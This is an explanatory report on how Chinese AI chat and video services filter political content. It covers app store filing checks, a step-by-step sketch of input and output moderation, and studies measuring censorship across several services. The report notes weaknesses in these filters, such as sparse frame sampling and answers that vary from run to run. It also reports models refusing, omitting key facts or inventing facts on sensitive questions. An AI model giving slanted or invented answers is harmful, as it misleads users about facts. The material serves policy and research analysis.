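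In the case with the harshest known penalty, a court convicted the two main operators of Alien Chat, a companion chatbot, of producing obscene material for profit. It sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. Merits & Tree reports that the trial court cited the Interim Measures and treated generating the text as producing obscene material, even though users had prompted it. Both men appealed, and a Shanghai court heard the case on 14 January 2026.

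The same reasoning could apply to the operator of a video generator whose users make obscene clips. It would not automatically extend to political images, since the conviction was for an offence involving obscene material.

For many companies, an app store is likely to be the first to notice a missing filing. 解 and 赵 write that one large store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps on 31 July 2023, telling developers that they lacked the licences needed to operate in China. During the 2026 campaign, Huawei's store began checking filings and labels.

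Apple has introduced a similar check, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). Developers of apps distributed in mainland China must declare features such as image and video generation and provide their filing information. Those using another company's technology may also have to show that they have permission to use it. Developers must provide the information when they submit a new app, and by 31 January 2027 for existing apps. These checks do not affect a service that Sand AI offers only through a website, or only in app stores outside the mainland.

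## How and why do hosted services filter inputs and outputs?

A company that runs a video generator can try to prevent banned content by training the model to refuse, or by adding an input filter that checks what the user sends and an output filter that checks what the model makes. Chinese chat services use both training and filters, because trained refusals work only some of the time and the Interim Measures hold providers responsible for everything their services generate. Some Chinese companies also filter for users abroad, where their legal duty is less clear, and at least one American company has blocked images of China's leader by choice.

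### Why trained refusals are not enough

The most detailed measurements come from Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They studied external filters in five chat services, but also noticed refusals that came from the models themselves. DeepSeek's model, for instance, sometimes declined to explain what happened during the Great Leap Forward. On average, a question that drew such a refusal did so in only three of five attempts.

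Training can also change an answer without blocking it. When asked in simplified Chinese why the foreign minister Qin Gang was dismissed, Qwen replied in one of five runs that he had not been dismissed and that this was a normal rotation of officials. In the other four, it described his dismissal and the reports of an extramarital affair. Ablove and colleagues call these observations anecdotal. Some variation is normal because language models generate text partly at random.

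A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, published by CEIAS, a European think tank on Asia, describes a 2026 study that put 145 politically sensitive questions to nine models. The Chinese models refused 30 to 60% of the time, and the Western ones 0 to 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, they often left out key information or invented facts. The developers may have wanted some of those answers, since a model can also fail the CAC's tests by refusing too much.

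A harmless question can also produce a banned answer. When asked "Who is the leader of China?", DeepSeek's model named Xi Jinping, but the service's output filter blocked the answer in at least four of five runs in each language. Ablove and colleagues add that developers can't remove every objectionable passage from such large training sets, and that models may invent objectionable claims anyway. A video model could similarly add an unrequested flag or portrait to a street scene, which the provider can catch only by checking the result.

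### One request, step by step

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a crowd in a city square and types "the crowd cheers and the camera pulls back". This is a general example of how a service could handle the request, not a description of Sand AI's system.

The service first checks the photograph. It can compare the photograph with stored copies of banned pictures, which is fast and rarely produces a false match but misses any picture that nobody has added to the collection. A classifier can judge new pictures but makes more mistakes. *SafeVision* (2025) presents one such model, whose "Political" category includes politicians, ballot boxes, protests, rallies, flags and memes. A service that used this category might reject the photograph of the crowd because someone in it is holding a placard, whatever the country or the cause.

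The service could instead have a language model describe the picture and then search the description for banned words. This may work poorly if the model was trained to avoid the subject the service wants to detect. *The party's AI* (2025), a study by the Australian think tank ASPI, found that several Chinese models avoided words such as "crackdown", and even "Beijing", when they described photographs of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a shift from refusing sensitive pictures to reframing them.

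Even an accurate image check blocks many harmless pictures when banned ones are rare. Suppose users upload 100,000 pictures in a day, of which 100 are banned, and the check catches 95% of the banned pictures and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It blocks 95 banned pictures and 999 harmless ones, and misses five banned ones. A provider that worries more about the regulator than about user complaints may accept this, but 999 failed requests a day are a real problem for a provider competing for foreign customers.

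The service next checks the prompt. Searching for keywords takes almost no computation, but a keyword's meaning depends on the sentence. A language model can judge the whole sentence, with somewhat more computation. It can also consider the picture and the prompt together, which matters because a leader's portrait and the words "he falls down the stairs" might each pass if checked separately.

If both pass, the model generates the video, the step that takes by far the most computing. At the speeds reported in *MAGI-1*, the large model needs 24 H100 chips for about 11 seconds to generate a ten-second clip at 480p, equivalent to four and a half minutes on one chip. An image check typically takes well under a second on one chip. Blocking 1,000 uploads whose clips would otherwise be generated and then discarded saves about 75 chip-hours.

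The service then checks the frames. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240 frames. Software that examines one frame a second checks only ten of them and may miss a sign that appears briefly, while checking every frame takes 24 times as much computation. Single frames also don't show what a gesture means, and a clip with sound needs a separate check of any speech. If the service streams the video as the model makes it, the user may see a banned scene before the filter reacts. Holding back each one-second chunk until the software has checked it would prevent this and let the service abandon a bad clip early, but it would add a short delay.

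Finally, a service that must follow China's labelling rules adds the required labels, which takes little computation. This step doesn't judge the content, so the likely errors are missing or unreadable labels.

### What five chat services blocked

Ablove and colleagues wrote 80 potentially sensitive queries with three experts on Chinese information controls, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They sent all 240 versions to five services, five times each, between 9 and 16 March 2025. They also recorded the traffic between the browser and the server, which often showed whether the service had blocked the question or the answer.

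This table counts every query that a service blocked in at least one of the five runs:

| Service | Company | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | Baidu | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
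| Doubao | ByteDance | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

The spread is wide for companies that answer to the same regulator. The counts leave out refusals and slanted answers that come from training, so they can't be used to rank the services by how freely they discuss politics. Doubao, for example, blocked little, but the model itself sometimes refused to answer.

When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question before the model answered, it did so in all five runs. Baidu-Chat blocked at that stage only once, and otherwise blocked later, sometimes while searching the web. Kimi and DeepSeek also blocked some questions after a web search.

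Output blocking was much less consistent. Only 29 of 349 output-blocked queries had their output blocked in all five runs. There were only 240 queries, so the 349 must count some of them more than once, presumably once for each service. The inconsistency makes sense because the question stays the same from run to run while the answer changes, and an answer that happens to avoid a sensitive name may pass.

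DeepSeek and Qwen also wasted computation by blocking answers late, often after sending nearly the whole answer to the user's computer. The waste is small for text, but it would be far larger for a video service that worked the same way.

The study covers text chat in one week of 2025. It doesn't include Sand AI or any video generator, so its error rates can't be applied to video. The difference between input and output blocking probably still applies, because an uploaded picture is fixed, like a text prompt, while a generated clip varies.

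### Tests with pictures

ASPI's study is closer to Sand AI's case because it used images as input, though the models described them rather than animating them. The researchers collected 160 images on 12 sensitive topics, along with three control groups, and ran the same models through different hosts, which makes it possible to separate the effects of the host's filter from those of the model's training.

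Alibaba's Qwen3 VL responded to fewer than 30% of the prompts with sensitive images when the researchers used it through Alibaba Cloud International. Through an American host, it responded to 98% in English, 80% in simplified Chinese and 65% in traditional Chinese. Most of the blocking therefore came from Alibaba's filters. In its error messages, Alibaba said that either the "input data" or the "output data" might be inappropriate, which suggests that it checks both prompts and responses. The refusals on the American host almost always came from the model itself, so training accounts for some of the remaining blocking.

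The contrast was even sharper for GLM, from the Chinese company Z.AI. On Z.AI's own service, it didn't respond to any image of Communist Party leaders or Uyghur protests, but on an American host it responded to nearly everything.

Alibaba's service also blocked harmless pictures. It responded to only 85% of the control images, which mainly showed foreign protests such as Black Lives Matter and the Indian farmers' protest of 2020. The same model on the American host responded to all of them. ASPI suggests that the filter treats protest itself as sensitive, an error that could also affect the crowd in the earlier example.

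It is harder to tell whether a refusal comes from a filter or from the model's training without a second host for comparison. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) separates error messages, canned refusals and refusals that the model generates, and notes that a generated refusal may only mean that the model doesn't know the person it was asked about. Ablove and colleagues found models repeating their own refusals word for word, so fixed wording doesn't prove that there is a filter. A video site gives a tester even less evidence, since the user may see only an error.

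### Baidu, Kling and Midjourney

There seems to be no comparable measurement of image or video generators, so the evidence comes from journalists and users who tried a few prompts. Baidu's image generator, ERNIE-ViLG, was already filtering prompts in 2022, when a test version ran on the American site Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *China's Baidu blocks political content for its image AI*, it rejected "Tiananmen Square" with a message that the input broke the relevant rules. The Deep Synthesis Provisions and the Interim Measures were not yet in force, so these AI rules cannot have been Baidu's original reason for filtering, although it already had to follow older Chinese laws on online content.

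80 Level's *New Chinese Text-to-Image AI Model ERNIE-ViLG Censors Political Content* reports that Baidu's filter accepted "government" but rejected "British government", and that it blocked the name of Baidu's own chief executive. Baidu may have blocked the name to protect the company's image, since Communist Party doctrine hardly explains it.

Kling, a video generator from the Beijing company Kuaishou, is the closest match to Sand AI's hosted service. Kuaishou first offered it through a waiting list to people with Chinese phone numbers, then opened it to anyone with an email address. Digital Watch's *China's new video-generating AI faces limitations due to political censorship* reports that prompts about democracy in China, Xi Jinping and the Tiananmen protests returned errors. The filter blocked these prompts before generation, which also saved Kuaishou money because it let users make some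 videos for free. Digital Trends reports that users got 66 free credits a day, enough for six videos at ten credits each.

Digital Watch considers government pressure the likely cause of Kling's filter. That is plausible, but Kling started as a product for people in China, so Kuaishou may have kept the filter when it opened the service to foreigners.

A company without a Chinese parent can make the same choice. Midjourney, an American image generator, banned pictures of Xi while allowing those of other leaders, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping*. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, wrote that "we just want to minimize drama". He argued that satire of Chinese politics could endanger people in China who used the service and contributed too little to be worth the trouble.

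Holz may also have wanted to keep Midjourney available in China. *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024) tested whether China interferes with the system that turns website names into addresses. It found that China blocked ChatGPT this way but not Midjourney. It found no such block on Claude either, so the ban on images of Xi may have made no difference.

### Why filter a service aimed abroad?

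If mainland users can access a service, legal duty is the simplest explanation for its filtering, because the provider must review both inputs and results. If only foreigners can use it, whether the provider has that duty depends on how far the Deep Synthesis Provisions reach. ASPI confirmed that the GLM servers it tested were in Singapore, so a company's filtering isn't necessarily limited to servers in China. The motive could still be legal, since engineers in Beijing can run servers in Singapore. Evidence of who operates the service, and of any legal advice or instructions from the CAC, would be more useful for determining the motive than the server's location.

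A company may also use one moderation system for all markets because a second one costs money to build, update and test. Ablove and colleagues repeated their tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found the same consistent input blocking. In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders (RSF) describes censorship and propaganda in DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen even with test accounts set to New York, although it tested in simplified Chinese. These results fit a single worldwide system, but neither study included a comparison from inside mainland China.

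A company may filter its mainland and foreign sites separately. *One App, Two Systems* (Ruan et al., 2016, cited in Ablove et al.) found that WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, had one censorship policy in China and another abroad. To test for a shared system, a researcher could submit the same pictures to a company's mainland and foreign sites. If both sites made the same mistakes, such as rejecting a picture of an Indian farmers' protest, that would be strong evidence of one system. A shorter list of banned subjects on the foreign site would mean the company had decided what to block there.

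A company with staff, investors or other business in China has a reason to filter even if no rule covers its foreign site. A clip that mocks Xi can spread far beyond the site that made it, and officials could respond by putting pressure on the parent company. It is hard to tell this motive from legal duty by testing the filter, because both would lead a company to block much the same pictures. It would help to compare Chinese-founded companies that still have staff in China with ones that have moved everyone out, or to see whether a company relaxes its filter after such a move.

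Commercial caution usually leads to broader restrictions. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 blocked prompts naming Joe Biden and Angela Merkel, according to The Decoder, but produced pictures of protesters in Tiananmen Square. ByteDance stopped users from uploading photographs of real people to its video model Seedance 2.0 one day after it went viral, without giving a reason. Trivium China's *ByteDance stops uploads of human photos for seedance 2.0* (2026) interprets this as an attempt to limit risk in advance. Osawa and Liu report in *ByteDance Suspends Launch of Video AI Model After Copyright Disputes With Hollywood* that the company also put the model's global launch on hold. A Chinese video company thus has reasons to restrict uploads that are unrelated to Chinese politics.

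If a filter rejects politicians from every country, the reason could be ordinary caution or a moderation tool with a general political category. If it rejects only subjects sensitive in Beijing, explanations connected with China become more likely, but Midjourney's ban was just as narrow and its founder gave commercial and cultural reasons. A list of blocked pictures therefore can't establish the motive by itself. A contract can't either, because many companies reserve a right to review content, as SandAI does for Gaga. Better evidence would be dated instructions to moderators, or a comparison of a moderation supplier's default settings with those the company chose.
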